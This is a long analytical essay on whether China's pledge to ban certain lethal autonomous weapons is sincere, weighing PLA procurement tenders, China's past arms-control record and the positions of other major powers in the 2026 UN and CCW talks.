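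Norinco, the arms company that once marketed a blinding laser, makes some of the newer ground machines. In February 2025 it unveiled the P60, a vehicle that can reportedly travel at 50 kilometres an hour and do combat-support work by itself. Its autonomy covers driving and support, not attacks. On 3 December 2026 Norinco unveiled a humanoid robot soldier. The Reuters report that AsiaOne reprinted as *China to showcase stealth jets, robot soldiers at its biggest air show* (2026) gives no details of what the robot can do on its own.

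### What China sells and what its armed forces ask for

China is one of the world's leading exporters of armed drones, but those it has sold so far are not fully autonomous. Mako counts more than a dozen conflict zones that Chinese armed drones have reached. He describes models such as the Wing Loong II and the CH-4 as mainly remotely piloted, with autonomy limited to navigation and basic targeting. He sees little reason to expect restraint when China has weapons with greater autonomy to sell. The exports so far neither confirm nor refute that prediction.

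Chinese companies are offering newer designs abroad. A scale model of the GJ-11 was on display at an arms fair in Abu Dhabi in January 2026. The following month, according to a guest commentary for RUSI, a defence institute in London, a state-linked Chinese firm in Riyadh showed a robot dog that carried four anti-tank missiles and was ready for production and built for export. Neither display shows how much the weapon would do without an operator.

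Military tenders are probably a better guide to what China's officers want, since officers write them to get things built. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. One was for a system to control more than 80 airborne assets at once, over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for software to help missiles distinguish targets from background clutter. Most of the targeting requests dealt with finding, identifying and tracking targets, which are the steps before a person or machine decides to attack.

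The researchers, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found no requests for major weapons systems. They largely set aside robots and autonomous vehicles for later work and could not see classified tenders. Many budgets were small, and deadlines were often three to six months, which suggests the projects were experiments. The study is therefore strong evidence that the PLA wants AI for many military tasks, but only indirect evidence about weapons that attack by themselves.

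A request also doesn't show that the PLA bought anything. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* counts 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded to 1,560 organizations in the same two years. A Reuters investigation, which The Jerusalem Post carried in October 2025, looked more directly at weapons and found two dozen tenders and patents for drones that recognize and track targets and work in formation "with little human intervention". Reuters could not establish whether all the products existed, or whether anyone had fulfilled a November 2024 tender for robot dogs that scout in packs.

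The tenders support the argument in a way its proponents don't mention. Like other armies, the PLA wants weapons that hit the right target, and it is paying for software that improves target recognition. China's ban covers only weapons that kill regardless of target, so each improvement takes a weapon further outside it. China could therefore continue the programme and keep the pledge for decades.

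### Whether the pledge changed any weapon

China is not publicly known to have cancelled, delayed or altered a weapon because of its pledge. Kania and Mako would expect this, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds. China publishes little about how it reviews new weapons for legality, and a cancelled project might leave no public trace. Even a sincere Chinese government would have no duty to change anything until other states join a ban.

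The most promising exception came on 30 November 2026, when China announced restrictions on exports of legged robots. Song Zhongping, a military commentator, told *Global Times* that China was concerned about people converting humanoid robots into lethal weapons. If the restrictions stop sales like the one advertised in Riyadh, Chinese companies will lose money, and China will have limited the spread of a technology useful for autonomous weapons.

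But nobody quoted in the Reuters report connects the restrictions with the talks in Geneva, and governments restrict exports for many reasons, including to keep a technological lead. The restrictions also leave the PLA free to buy what it likes, and Norinco unveiled its robot soldier three days after the announcement. The restrictions would be a real counterexample if an official explanation for them cited China's position on autonomous weapons.

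Some Chinese programmes reportedly keep a person in charge of the final decision to attack, but the Communist Party has reasons apart from the pledge to want control over its armed forces. DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026) reports that writers in *PLA Daily* consider drone warfare too fast for China's chain of command, while American analysts doubt that the party will let officers decide for themselves. If those analysts are right, the party has little reason to let drones attack without human approval.

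Leaders who distrust their officers might also come to prefer a machine that follows its instructions exactly. *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), a *Foreign Affairs* essay by the CSET researchers reposted on QOSHE, argues that Chinese leaders may be tempted to use AI as a substitute for weak and inexperienced officers. The essay is about software that advises commanders, not weapons that fire themselves. Still, Kania's 2018 view that central control would keep the PLA away from full autonomy looks less secure than it did.

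In 2021 CSET's *Harnessed Lightning* reported that several Chinese officers had expressed "serious reservations" about developing lethal autonomous weapons. Such officers might slow a programme down, but their reservations are not evidence that a diplomatic pledge has slowed one.

### How well the argument holds up

The weapons programme does not breach the pledge. China offered to ban only use, and on any natural reading of the five characteristics, the ban would not cover the swarms and robots anyway. China is therefore not being hypocritical, but for a reason that supports the critics' main point: the pledge and the programme have almost nothing to do with each other.

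A more serious objection is that narrow bans can grow. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of chemical and biological weapons but allowed states to make and keep them. Treaties of 1972 and 1993 then banned development and possession as well, so it would have been a mistake to dismiss the 1925 text as an empty gesture. China's proposal could expand in the same way. It would establish that armies may not use some autonomous weapons, and later conferences could add to the list.

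Defenders of the argument can reasonably reply that the 1925 protocol covered weapons armies had used on a huge scale a few years earlier, so states accepted a real limit even though many reserved the right to retaliate. China's list describes a weapon that nobody is known to have. China also has not built on its first step, since after 2022 it added conditions and stopped mentioning a ban in its statements.

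If the pledge required China to give up nothing, why didn't the five states that rejected negotiations in April 2018 make it too? Perhaps they thought that talks on even a narrow ban would lead to a wider one. If so, China took a small risk that they refused to take, and its pledge means a little. Kania's remarks about public opinion suggest another answer. An American government that endorsed a narrow ban would face campaigners, legislators and journalists demanding a wider one, while the Chinese government faces much less pressure of that kind. That is a plausible explanation for the democracies' refusal, but it doesn't explain Russia's.

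The hardest part of this view to defend is its claim about intent. The definition certainly restricts China very little, but that doesn't prove that its diplomats chose it for that reason. Kania wrote only that China "might be" ambiguous on purpose. Diplomats thinking of the unstoppable killing machines of science fiction could have written the same five characteristics in good faith. But the motive matters less to other governments than it seems, because either way, a pledge that requires nothing of China is poor evidence of its willingness to accept limits.

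If supporters of this view treat new weapons as proof that the pledge is empty, and attribute any restraint to the party's desire for control, then nothing China does could count in its favour. They should say in advance what evidence would change their minds.

Chinese support for banning weapons with only one or two of the five characteristics would be evidence against this view. For instance, a ban on all weapons that can't be recalled would affect swarms that keep operating without a signal, and CETC would have to redesign a feature it advertises. It would also be evidence if the PLA's tenders began to require a recall link, or human approval of each strike, and gave China's international position as the reason. CSET's researchers already have thousands of Chinese tenders and could search them for such clauses. A third sign would be China refusing to sell an autonomous weapon to a willing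 customer when a competitor was ready to supply one.

None of these has happened, as far as anyone outside China can tell. In September 2026 China did let the expert group adopt a much wider description of autonomous weapons than its own. That counts slightly against Mako, who had expected China to continue using its narrow criteria to keep states divided. But a description does not oblige anyone to give up a weapon, and Mako had also predicted that China would make modest concessions on wording.

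## The view that the pledge is a sincere but conditional offer

Chinese officials say China would accept a binding rule on autonomous weapons if its rivals did too and the rule didn't restrict ordinary defence. Nobody has yet offered China such a rule. If the officials are right, the weapons programmes show only that China won't disarm first, and the narrow definition may be an attempt to find a ban limited enough for the United States and Russia to join.

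### The officials' case

In December 2021, Li Song, then China's disarmament ambassador, told the CCW's parties that restraint was a matter for "countries, especially great powers". He also opposed using AI to seek "absolute military superiority", according to South China Morning Post's *Time to set global rules for AI warfare*. He named no country, but he probably had the United States in mind. A ban without the United States would not cover the weapons that worry China most. Mako, in his first article for the Lieber Institute, says China prefers the expert group because the major powers belong to it. China's papers ask for consensus, so in practice any rule would need American and Russian agreement.

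The argument for settling definitions first is about dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. The software that lets a delivery robot recognize a pedestrian can also help a missile recognize a truck. In 2022 China warned that because of this overlap, broader discussions would raise more concerns and make any outcome less likely. It wanted the group to discuss only platforms that carry a lethal payload and can kill autonomously. It wrote that a reconnaissance drone might be highly autonomous without raising any humanitarian concern.

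China argued against general prohibitions by referring to the "killing chain", the sequence of observation, orientation, decision and action that leads to an attack. It reasoned that a weapon may be autonomous at only one link, and that this need not make it indiscriminate. China said a ban on autonomy as such could therefore weaken legitimate defence, and could even affect countries' rights to use the technology peacefully.

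A Chinese official could reasonably fear that a treaty against "autonomy" would give other governments a new reason to withhold technology. *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance* (Qiao-Franco and van Beek, 2025) traces American restrictions on chip exports to 2015, when the US government stopped Intel and other companies from supplying China's supercomputing laboratories. The paper describes escaping such restrictions as one of China's main practical goals abroad.

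Chinese scholars often put more of the blame on other countries. Many whom Qiao-Franco and van Beek cite argue that China has stressed coordination but found no willing partner in the West. According to *The US factor in Chinese perceptions of militarized AI*, a policy paper based on Chinese-language scholarship, American success in AI is a primary source of anxiety for Chinese strategists, who also treat the American military as a model to copy. These attitudes fit a conditional offer well, because people who fear a rival's lead have reason to want limits on both sides and to keep building until they get them.

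Some Chinese officers may want limits for their own reasons. *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* summarizes the work of Roberts and colleagues (2020), who attributed China's support for restrictions to military officials' concerns about using AI for attack. But position papers are poor evidence of what officers think. *The PRC considers military AI ethics* repeats a description of such papers as "more aspirational than actionable" and finds little in them about the PLA's actual views.

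The officials' arguments are reasonable, but they don't justify the five-part test. Dual-use technology is a reason to define the weapon clearly, but a clear definition can still be broad. The need for legitimate defence is a reason to exempt a ship's automatic gun, but neither argument justifies exempting a machine that hunts people and cannot be recalled just because it doesn't learn.

### What Chinese delegates told two researchers

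The best evidence of what the diplomats themselves believe is *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction* (2023), by Guangyu Qiao-Franco and Ingvild Bode, who study international norms on military AI. They interviewed Chinese delegates to the expert group and analysed what Chinese organizations do in the economy, science and technology, defence, and diplomacy.

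The delegates denied that China's definition was narrow. They expected weapons with no human oversight to appear first in technologically advanced countries such as the United States. To someone who believes this, the ban is a precaution against an American weapon and would give China some protection if it worked.

Diplomats have a reason to defend their government's position to foreign researchers, so their answers can't establish that the government is sincere. But the answers do make it less likely that everyone involved knows the banned weapon is a fiction, which is one version of the cynical reading. The delegates could also be sincere but mistaken about what the ban would cover.

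Qiao-Franco and Bode call China's position ambivalent, without concluding that it is sincere, and explain the ambivalence by competition inside China. Companies and laboratories want room to develop the technology, the armed forces want to use it, and diplomats want China to help write the rules. Each group has its own idea of how much human control is normal, and the official position shifts between them. If they are right, there may be no single intention behind the pledge. Outsiders would do better to ask which groups would have to give way before China signed any agreement, and the armed forces are surely one of them.

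Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson (2026), in *China and the Ethics of Military AI*, also found real debate in Chinese official, military and academic writing. But they found that China deliberately uses ambiguity to balance international cooperation against national security, which is close to what Kania suspected in 2018.

Qiao-Franco has also described how much China's position shifts. In *Hoe China jojoot met AI*, an article about China's "yo-yoing" over AI in the Dutch university newspaper Mare, she recalls that China was one of the first countries to call for safe military AI, in 2016. According to the article, China wanted a binding ban on developing weapons outside human control. In its own 2016 paper, China made a more modest request, for a protocol on the use of such weapons rather than their development.

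### Two nuclear promises

A government's record on earlier limits is better evidence than its explanations. China's oldest pledge of this kind dates from 16 October 1964, the day of its first nuclear test, when it promised never to be the first to use nuclear weapons, at any time or under any circumstances. Like the 2018 offer on autonomous weapons, the promise covers use but not possession, but it came with no conditions. China made it without waiting for the other nuclear powers, though it has often asked them to make the same promise.

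China gave up little in 1964 when it promised not to use nuclear weapons first. It had a handful of bombs and no missile that could reach America, and a first strike on either superpower would have been suicidal. But a government that takes such a promise seriously gives up the threat of nuclear retaliation against a conventional invasion, and in 1969 China was fighting border clashes with a much better-armed Soviet Union. For decades China's forces were consistent with the promise. The arsenal was small, and outside analysts believe that China stored most warheads apart from their missiles.

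China has kept its promise not to use nuclear weapons first, but no country has used one since 1945, and outsiders can't verify China's intentions. The promise has become harder to judge because China has built hundreds of missile silos in recent years and had about 600 warheads by 2025. These forces don't break the promise, but they make first use less implausible than it was in 1964, so China now gives up more by keeping it.

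The nuclear test ban is a better case, because China gave up something it was using. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty forbids all nuclear explosions. China signed it on 24 September 1996, the day it opened for signature, along with the United States, Russia, Britain and France. By then China had carried out 45 tests, compared with more than a thousand by the United States. The Americans also had better computers for simulating explosions and far more test data to put into them, so a halt to testing locked in China's disadvantage.

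China bargained hard before it agreed. It wanted an exception for "peaceful" nuclear explosions but gave that up in June 1996 in return for a chance to reopen the matter ten years later. It worried that other states would use inspections to spy, and it secured a rule that 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council must approve each inspection. It kept testing throughout the negotiations. It carried out its last test on 29 July 1996 and announced a moratorium the same day, starting on 30 July.

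China has signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty but never ratified it. The United States hasn't ratified it either, after its Senate rejected it in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty cannot take effect unless all three ratify it, so China's restraint rests on its signature and its moratorium on nuclear testing.

Whether China has kept to the moratorium is now in dispute. American officials have raised suspicions about its test site since 2020, and in February 2026 a senior State Department official accused China of carrying out a small nuclear test on 22 June 2020. China denied it. The head of the organization that runs the treaty's monitoring stations said they had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test explosion at that time. However, the network is designed to detect blasts equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and could miss a smaller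 one. If the accusation is true, China broke its pledge in the way that was hardest to detect. Even so, it has carried out no known large test for thirty years, even though a designer of new warheads would have wanted some.

### Chemical weapons, mines and lasers

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the most demanding treaty China has accepted in this field. It forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical weapons, and inspectors check compliance, including at ordinary chemical factories. China signed in January 1993 and deposited its ratification on 25 April 1997, the same day as the United States.

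China declared that it had once made chemical weapons but had none left. If that was true, it mainly gave up secrecy. This was a real concession for a government that dislikes foreign inspection, because China has one of the world's largest chemical industries and international inspectors have visited its plants hundreds of times. China also gained a good deal, since the United States and Russia had to destroy tens of thousands of tonnes of chemical agents and Japan had to pay to remove the chemical shells its army left in China in 1945.

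No one has shown that China broke the convention. The US State Department says it cannot certify China's compliance, citing research on toxins and drugs that could serve as weapons. Such research is hard to interpret because hospitals and armies may be interested in the same compounds.

The CCW's amended protocol on landmines, agreed in 1996, is a more ordinary case. It requires anti-personnel mines to contain enough metal for a detector to find, and it requires armies to fence and mark minefields unless the mines destroy themselves, but it doesn't ban the mines. These rules affected China directly because its Type 72 mine, which armies and guerrillas had laid in many countries, was mostly plastic. In 1996 China also stopped exporting mines that failed the new standard, although it had been one of the largest suppliers.

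China joined the protocol in 1998 but used a clause that let it postpone the most expensive requirements for nine years. It says it has since complied, and in its November 2025 paper it wrote that it had "faithfully fulfilled" its CCW obligations, submitted its reports on time and given demining support to more than 40 countries since 1998. The demining is well known, but the protocol has no inspectors to confirm China's claim that it met its obligations.

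China named the protocol on blinding lasers as its model for autonomous weapons. It became bound by the protocol in 1998, ten years before the United States. Norinco had advertised the ZM-87 laser in 1995 and had apparently withdrawn it from sale by 1996, but production reportedly continued until 2000, with 22 made in total. Production would not have broken the protocol, which forbids only use and transfer.

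At least one of these lasers may have reached North Korea. In 2003 someone there aimed a laser at two American helicopters near the border, and press reports suggested that the laser was a ZM-87. It isn't clear when or how North Korea would have acquired it, but a sale before 1998 would have been legal.

China has meanwhile kept lasers meant to dazzle eyes or sensors temporarily. In 2015 its military press showed soldiers with several portable models. In 2018 the United States complained that lasers from China's base in Djibouti had slightly injured two American airmen, which China denied. Neither case proves a breach, because the protocol covers only lasers designed to blind permanently. China seems to have given up a weapon that few armies were buying and kept similar ones that are still legal.

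### The treaties China declined

China has refused to join the two treaties that would have made it give up weapons it held in large numbers, the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over an area. Officials defended the mines as a cheap way to protect long land borders. They also spoke of balancing humanitarian concerns against legitimate military needs. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs used almost the same wording in October 2025, when it said a binding instrument on autonomous weapons should wait until conditions are mature.

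The United States and Russia stayed out of both treaties too, so China's refusals fit the officials' account. They also fit the simpler explanation that China keeps weapons it finds useful. The two explanations are hard to tell apart because the major powers tend to find the same weapons useful and stay out of the same treaties.

One episode does support the officials. In 2011 the CCW's parties discussed a protocol that would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980. The United States, Russia and China supported it, but it failed because about fifty other states thought it would undermine the stronger treaty of 2008. China was evidently willing to accept some limit on a weapon it possessed, as long as its rivals accepted the same one. But the limit mostly covered old stock, which armies would have had to replace anyway.

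The Arms Trade Treaty is harder to explain this way. It requires governments to assess whether the weapons they export might be used to commit atrocities. China joined in 2020, the year after President Trump renounced the American signature, and Russia has never signed, so China doesn't always wait for its rivals. But each government makes its own assessments under the treaty, and joining just after an American withdrawal made China look good.

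### Johnston's argument about image

Alastair Iain Johnston, a political scientist at Harvard, thinks concern for image can explain much more than easy gestures. *Social States* (2008), his book on China's behaviour in international institutions between 1980 and 2000, asks why China accepted limits that seemed to hurt it. The usual answers are that other states paid it, threatened it or persuaded it that the limits were good for its security. Johnston argued for another mechanism, which he called social influence. A government may change its behaviour because it wants approval and fears criticism, even if its view of its own security stays the same.

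The theory predicts that such a government would concede mainly in public forums, and mostly after a large majority has already formed. It would hold out until it was nearly alone. Its officials would justify the decision by the country's international standing rather than claim that it makes the country safer.

Johnston found this pattern in the test ban. China's weapons community had good reasons to oppose the treaty, and he found no bribe or threat large enough to outweigh them. As agreement came closer, China dropped one demand after another. Officials and specialists he interviewed described the treaty as an international trend that a responsible major power could not be seen to resist. He also applied the argument to the amended landmine protocol, which China accepted while campaigners were building support for a full ban.

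Critics can dispute that China gave up much by signing the test ban. China completed a series of tests just before signing, and it may have already learned most of what it needed. In 1999 an American congressional committee alleged that China had also stolen designs for modern US warheads. But Johnston's argument requires only that China would have been better off, in purely military terms, with the right to go on testing.

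China was also under some material pressure. Japan suspended most of its grant aid in 1995 in protest at the tests, but its much larger loans continued, so the suspension is unlikely to have decided the matter. A better objection is that image has material value. In the mid-1990s China wanted trade, technology and World Trade Organization membership, and a reputation for obstruction might have made all three harder to get. Johnston's interviews can't easily rule this out, because an official who cares about "image" may have either reason in mind, or both.

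China's refusal to join the landmine treaty is also awkward for him. More than 160 states joined at one time or another and public feeling was strong, but China stayed out. Since 2005 it has voted for the annual UN resolution supporting the treaty, which earns it some approval without requiring it to give up any mines. The United States and Russia probably absorbed much of the criticism for staying out. If so, concern for image has produced real limits only where China risked standing apart from the other major powers.

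Johnston's evidence also ends in 2000. After the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, China was trying to regain acceptance in institutions that other countries had built. It is much stronger now and may mind criticism less.

### Which conditions held in Geneva

The table shows the circumstances of each decision. Under the heading about rivals, "yes" means the United States and Russia had accepted the text, even if they ratified it later or not at all.

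| Limit | Military cost to China | Rivals accepted the text | Outside checks | China's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No first use of nuclear weapons | Low at first, higher now | No | None | Promised it alone |
| Nuclear test ban | High | Yes | Monitoring stations | Signed, not ratified |
| Chemical weapons treaty | Mostly loss of secrecy | Yes | Inspectors | Joined |
| Amended landmine protocol | Moderate | Yes | States' own reports | Joined, with a delay |
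| Blinding-laser protocol | Low | Yes | None | Joined |
| Landmine and cluster-munition bans | High | No | States' own reports | Declined |

China made its largest concessions, on nuclear testing and on inspections of its chemical industry, when the United States and Russia had accepted the same terms. Outsiders could also check compliance to some degree, and the treaties covered something fairly definite, such as a nuclear explosion. If China had refused the test ban, it would have been conspicuous as the only declared nuclear power outside it. China doesn't seem to have needed its rivals to be legally bound first, since it joined the landmine and laser protocols before the United States did.

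There are too few cases to tell how much each condition mattered. But the main one, agreement among the major powers, was clearly not met in the talks on autonomous weapons. In September 2026, Russia said it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that the weapons could even reduce harm, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of the session. At the conference that November, Løvold reported, a clear majority at first backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. He blames Russia and the United States for the plan's failure and mentions no Chinese objection. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also attributes the weak result to opposition from large arms producers such as Russia and the United States.

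China also faced little risk of isolation. When it abstained on the General Assembly's 2025 resolution, the United States and Russia voted against it and so drew most of the criticism. The final bargaining in November 2026 took place behind closed doors, where the kind of pressure Johnston describes is weakest.

The September characterization partly met the demand for a definition. No one has proposed a convincing way to check compliance, and China hasn't asked for one. Its 2022 paper doesn't propose inspection or monitoring. That is strange for a government that worries mainly about what its rivals will build, although the laser protocol it took as a model has no compliance checks either.

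So even if the offer is sincere, China's past behaviour gives little reason to expect it to have bound itself by now. Its failure to do so therefore does not refute this reading, but it does not support it either. Evidence for the reading would be a case in which the United States accepted a limit on military AI and China followed.

The summits on responsible military AI, which produce voluntary declarations, come closest. China and the United States both endorsed the first declaration, at The Hague in 2023. In Seoul in 2024, the United States endorsed the declaration and China did not. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reported that both declined at the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. The Chinese official there, Li Chijiang, spoke instead about China's own concept of "human-centered" military AI. The Seoul declaration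 was not binding, and China may have disliked its wording or the group of governments behind it, but American agreement was not enough to get China to endorse it.

China also passed up an easy chance to back treaty negotiations in September 2026. Austria told the CCW's parties that more discussion would settle nothing and asked for a mandate to negotiate. China spoke next, welcoming the expert group's report but asking only for a "mutually acceptable mandate". Russia was very likely to block negotiations anyway, so if China had wanted only praise, it could have supported Austria at almost no risk. Its caution therefore counts against the view that it says whatever sounds best. It also counts against the view that China is eager for a treaty, since the group had just gone some way towards resolving China's main complaint, the lack of a definition.

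## The view that every major military power pledges this way

A third view holds that all governments with strong armed forces, including China's, offer to give up the new weapons they don't want, keep the rest, and prefer talks in which they hold a veto. If so, China's narrow definition and added conditions show only that it acts like other major military powers, and anyone who calls its pledge a trick should say the same of several other governments' pledges.

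Outsiders can check much of this view, because the other powers have described what they mean by autonomous weapons, voted on the same resolutions and negotiated over the same drafts.

### What the other powers offer to ban

The United States has one of the widest definitions and offers no new ban. Pentagon Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and rewritten by the Biden administration in January 2023, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. That covers a radar-seeking loitering munition and even a ship's automatic gun that a sailor supervises, and the directive forbids neither. It requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary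 of defense can waive the review when the military need is urgent.

The directive is an internal order, so the United States can change it without asking anyone. President Trump ordered an update in June 2026, and the Pentagon had not released one by late September, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). But the directive demands more than China's proposal in one respect, because it has applied to American programmes since 2012, including at the development stage, while China's proposal would bind nobody until states had agreed a treaty. Outsiders know of no similar rule for the PLA.

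The directive also hasn't stopped the Pentagon from seeking large numbers of autonomous weapons. In August 2023 it announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, expressly to offset China's advantage in numbers. It reportedly had hundreds of them by the deadline.

In Geneva that year, the United States and several allies drafted articles that would rule out autonomous weapons designed to attack civilians and those whose effects nobody could control. They presented the articles as an application of existing law, and the United States was not offering to turn them into a treaty. Like the weapon China wants to ban, these weapons are already illegal, and few commanders would ask for them. But on paper the draft covered more weapons than China's list of five characteristics, because a weapon didn't need to have every fault to be ruled out.

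Britain came closest to China's method. For years its Ministry of Defence called a system autonomous only if it could understand "higher-level intent and direction" and choose how to carry them out. A drone that compared camera images with a stored list of tanks and attacked any match without human approval would have counted as automated, not autonomous. Using this definition, the government stated that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. It added that such weapons might never exist. The British pledge covered development, which China's 2018 offer did not, but Britain gave up nothing because nobody then knew how to build such a weapon.

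In 2018 a House of Lords committee complained that the British Ministry of Defence's definition of an autonomous weapon was out of step with those of other governments. The ministry at first refused to change it. By 2022 it had stopped offering an official definition and instead said it rejected weapons that attack without "context-appropriate human involvement". It has also argued for years that existing law is enough to regulate these weapons.

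The British case is the best evidence for this view, because a government with a free press and an active parliament did what China did and made a pledge about a weapon so advanced that no one had it. But members of the House of Lords could attack the British definition in public, and the ministry had to answer them. China's diplomats face nothing similar at home. Language models have also made "understanding intent" look much less remote than it did in 2018, so a definition that excludes every real weapon when a government writes it may later cover some. Chinese delegates make a similar argument about their own list.

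France has moved towards China's position. It rejected negotiations in April 2018, but in 2022 it joined Germany and several other European countries in proposing to outlaw fully autonomous lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. China is no longer the only permanent member of the Security Council to have proposed a ban. The French proposal is broader than the Chinese one because it does not require that a weapon be indiscriminate or able to learn. But few armies want a weapon outside their own chain of command, so France, like China, offered to give up something it had little reason to buy.

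Russia would not ban any autonomous weapons. Its papers to the expert group describe such a weapon as an uncrewed machine, "other than ordnance", that carries out combat or support missions without any operator involvement. The exception for ordnance suits Russia because it could exclude loitering munitions, which Russia has used in large numbers in Ukraine. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* (Volpi Hiebert, 2026) quotes a Russian diplomat acknowledging in May 2023 that many delegations put human control first but that for Russia "the priorities are somewhat different".

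India and Israel don't propose a new ban either. India thinks a binding instrument would be premature and worries that stigmatizing the technology would hold back countries that are still catching up. Israel argues that existing law is enough and that autonomy can make attacks more accurate.

The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that homes in on radar, shows how closely these positions follow the weapons each country has. Israel sold it to China in the 1990s, and a Chinese company later exhibited a close copy. India bought it too, and in May 2025 reportedly used its successor, the Harop, against Pakistani air defences. Israel, India and China disagree about whether to have a treaty, but none of them has proposed one that would clearly ban the Harpy.

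### Votes in the General Assembly

Since 2023 the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, has voted each autumn on a resolution about autonomous weapons. The resolutions are not binding, but the committee decides by majority, so no state can veto one, and the votes show where governments stand.

The resolutions have gradually gone further. The 2023 text requested a report on the views of governments and others, and passed by 164 votes to 5 with 8 abstentions. CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons* records that Russia and India voted against it, while China and Israel abstained. The 2024 text set up talks in New York open to every state. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) gives the result as 161 to 3, with 13 abstentions.

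In November 2025 the committee called on the CCW's parties to finish the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiation", as quoted by Stop Killer Robots. This time 156 states voted in favour, China abstained, and the United States joined Russia in voting no. The full Assembly, which votes again on whatever the committee adopts, passed the resolution that December by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025).

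Russia has opposed the resolution every year. In 2024 it told the committee that the text had an "unacceptable goal" and voted separately against ten of its paragraphs, according to Russia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024). The United States has been less consistent. Under President Biden it voted for the resolutions of 2023 and 2024, even though it opposed a treaty, and under President Trump it has voted against them. For two years, the United States supported a popular text that required nothing of its forces, as critics accuse China of doing, while Russia took the blame for objecting.

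The two countries have also opposed broader resolutions. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* describes two that the committee adopted in November 2025. One, on military AI in general, passed by 166 to 5 with 5 abstentions. The other, on the risks of putting AI into the systems that command nuclear weapons, passed by 115 to 8 with 44 abstentions. Governments were evidently more willing to endorse a general text than one about weapons that some of them own.

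On 29 October 2026 the First Committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

China did not vote against the resolution, but Løvold doesn't name the nine abstainers, so China may have abstained, voted yes or not taken part. This was the first of the four resolutions to ask outright for negotiations, so a yes would be a real change from 2025, when China insisted that conditions had to mature first. Another abstention would fit its habit of neither supporting the majority nor joining the opponents. The official UN roll call, which is public, lists every state's vote.

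China may have abstained in earlier years because it dislikes having the General Assembly direct the CCW. China has a veto there, and its Ministry of Foreign Affairs called the CCW "the most appropriate forum" in 2025.

### The military AI summits

The declarations from the three summits on responsible military AI are not binding, so a government risks very little by endorsing one. China endorsed only the first, at The Hague in 2023. Israel took part in that summit but did not sign. More than 60 countries, including the United States, supported the second declaration, in Seoul in 2024.

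China's reasons for refusing in Seoul are not obvious. The text included a passage on keeping human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but two months later Xi Jinping and President Biden affirmed much the same principle in Lima. China may have objected to the broader wording in Seoul, or to letting a group made up mostly of American allies take the lead on the subject.

Only 35 of the 85 countries at the A Coruña summit in February 2026 signed its declaration, by Volpi Hiebert's count. China and the United States both declined, and he lists Israel and Russia among the others that did not sign. The declaration was meant to put the ideas of the earlier summits into practice, and it drew on a report by a commission of experts who wanted humans to be responsible for a weapon from its design to its use. Support seems to have fallen as the texts became more practical, which we would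 expect if this view is right. The change of government in Washington is another likely cause, since some American allies may have been reluctant to sign without the United States.

China did not sign at the summits in Seoul or A Coruña. This fits the view that it acts like other major military powers better than the view that it makes pledges to win easy praise. A government seeking easy praise would have signed at both, and in A Coruña it could have embarrassed Washington at little risk.

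### What happened in Geneva in 2026

At the expert group's session in March, the United States refused the term "human control" and suggested "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. Many delegations objected that this wording would not protect civilians. China had endorsed human control in its papers of 2021 and 2022, so its official position on this point was closer to the majority's than America's was. American diplomats evidently opposed the term because they thought it might restrict them one day.

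China was not among the delegations that spoke most often. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted the statements at the group's open meetings. In March, Russia, Austria, Pakistan, the United States and Brazil each spoke at least ten times. At the final session, only Russia, the United States and South Korea had spoken that often by the last morning, 4 September. By then, 76 states had said they would negotiate on the basis of the group's text. Of these, 70 were parties to the CCW, a majority of its membership.

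The decisive bargaining took place that day, after the UN switched off its cameras and campaigners had to leave. American and Russian diplomats then spent nearly 15 hours revising the report, according to a *Washington Post* investigation summarized by IANS. Each delegation had about ten legal experts, roughly twice the number in many other delegations. They removed a requirement to consider ethics, as well as the safeguards on predictability and on human review of targets. Human Rights Watch added that the final report no longer mentioned the design and development of autonomous weapons. It also omitted earlier references to explainability and traceability, which help investigators find out why a system chose a target and who was responsible.

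In 2018 campaigners criticized China for offering to ban only the use of these weapons. Eight years later, the United States and Russia had steered the whole group towards a similar limit, as the loss of the words on design and development shows. This makes it harder to call the limit peculiar to China, though it doesn't make China's offer more generous.

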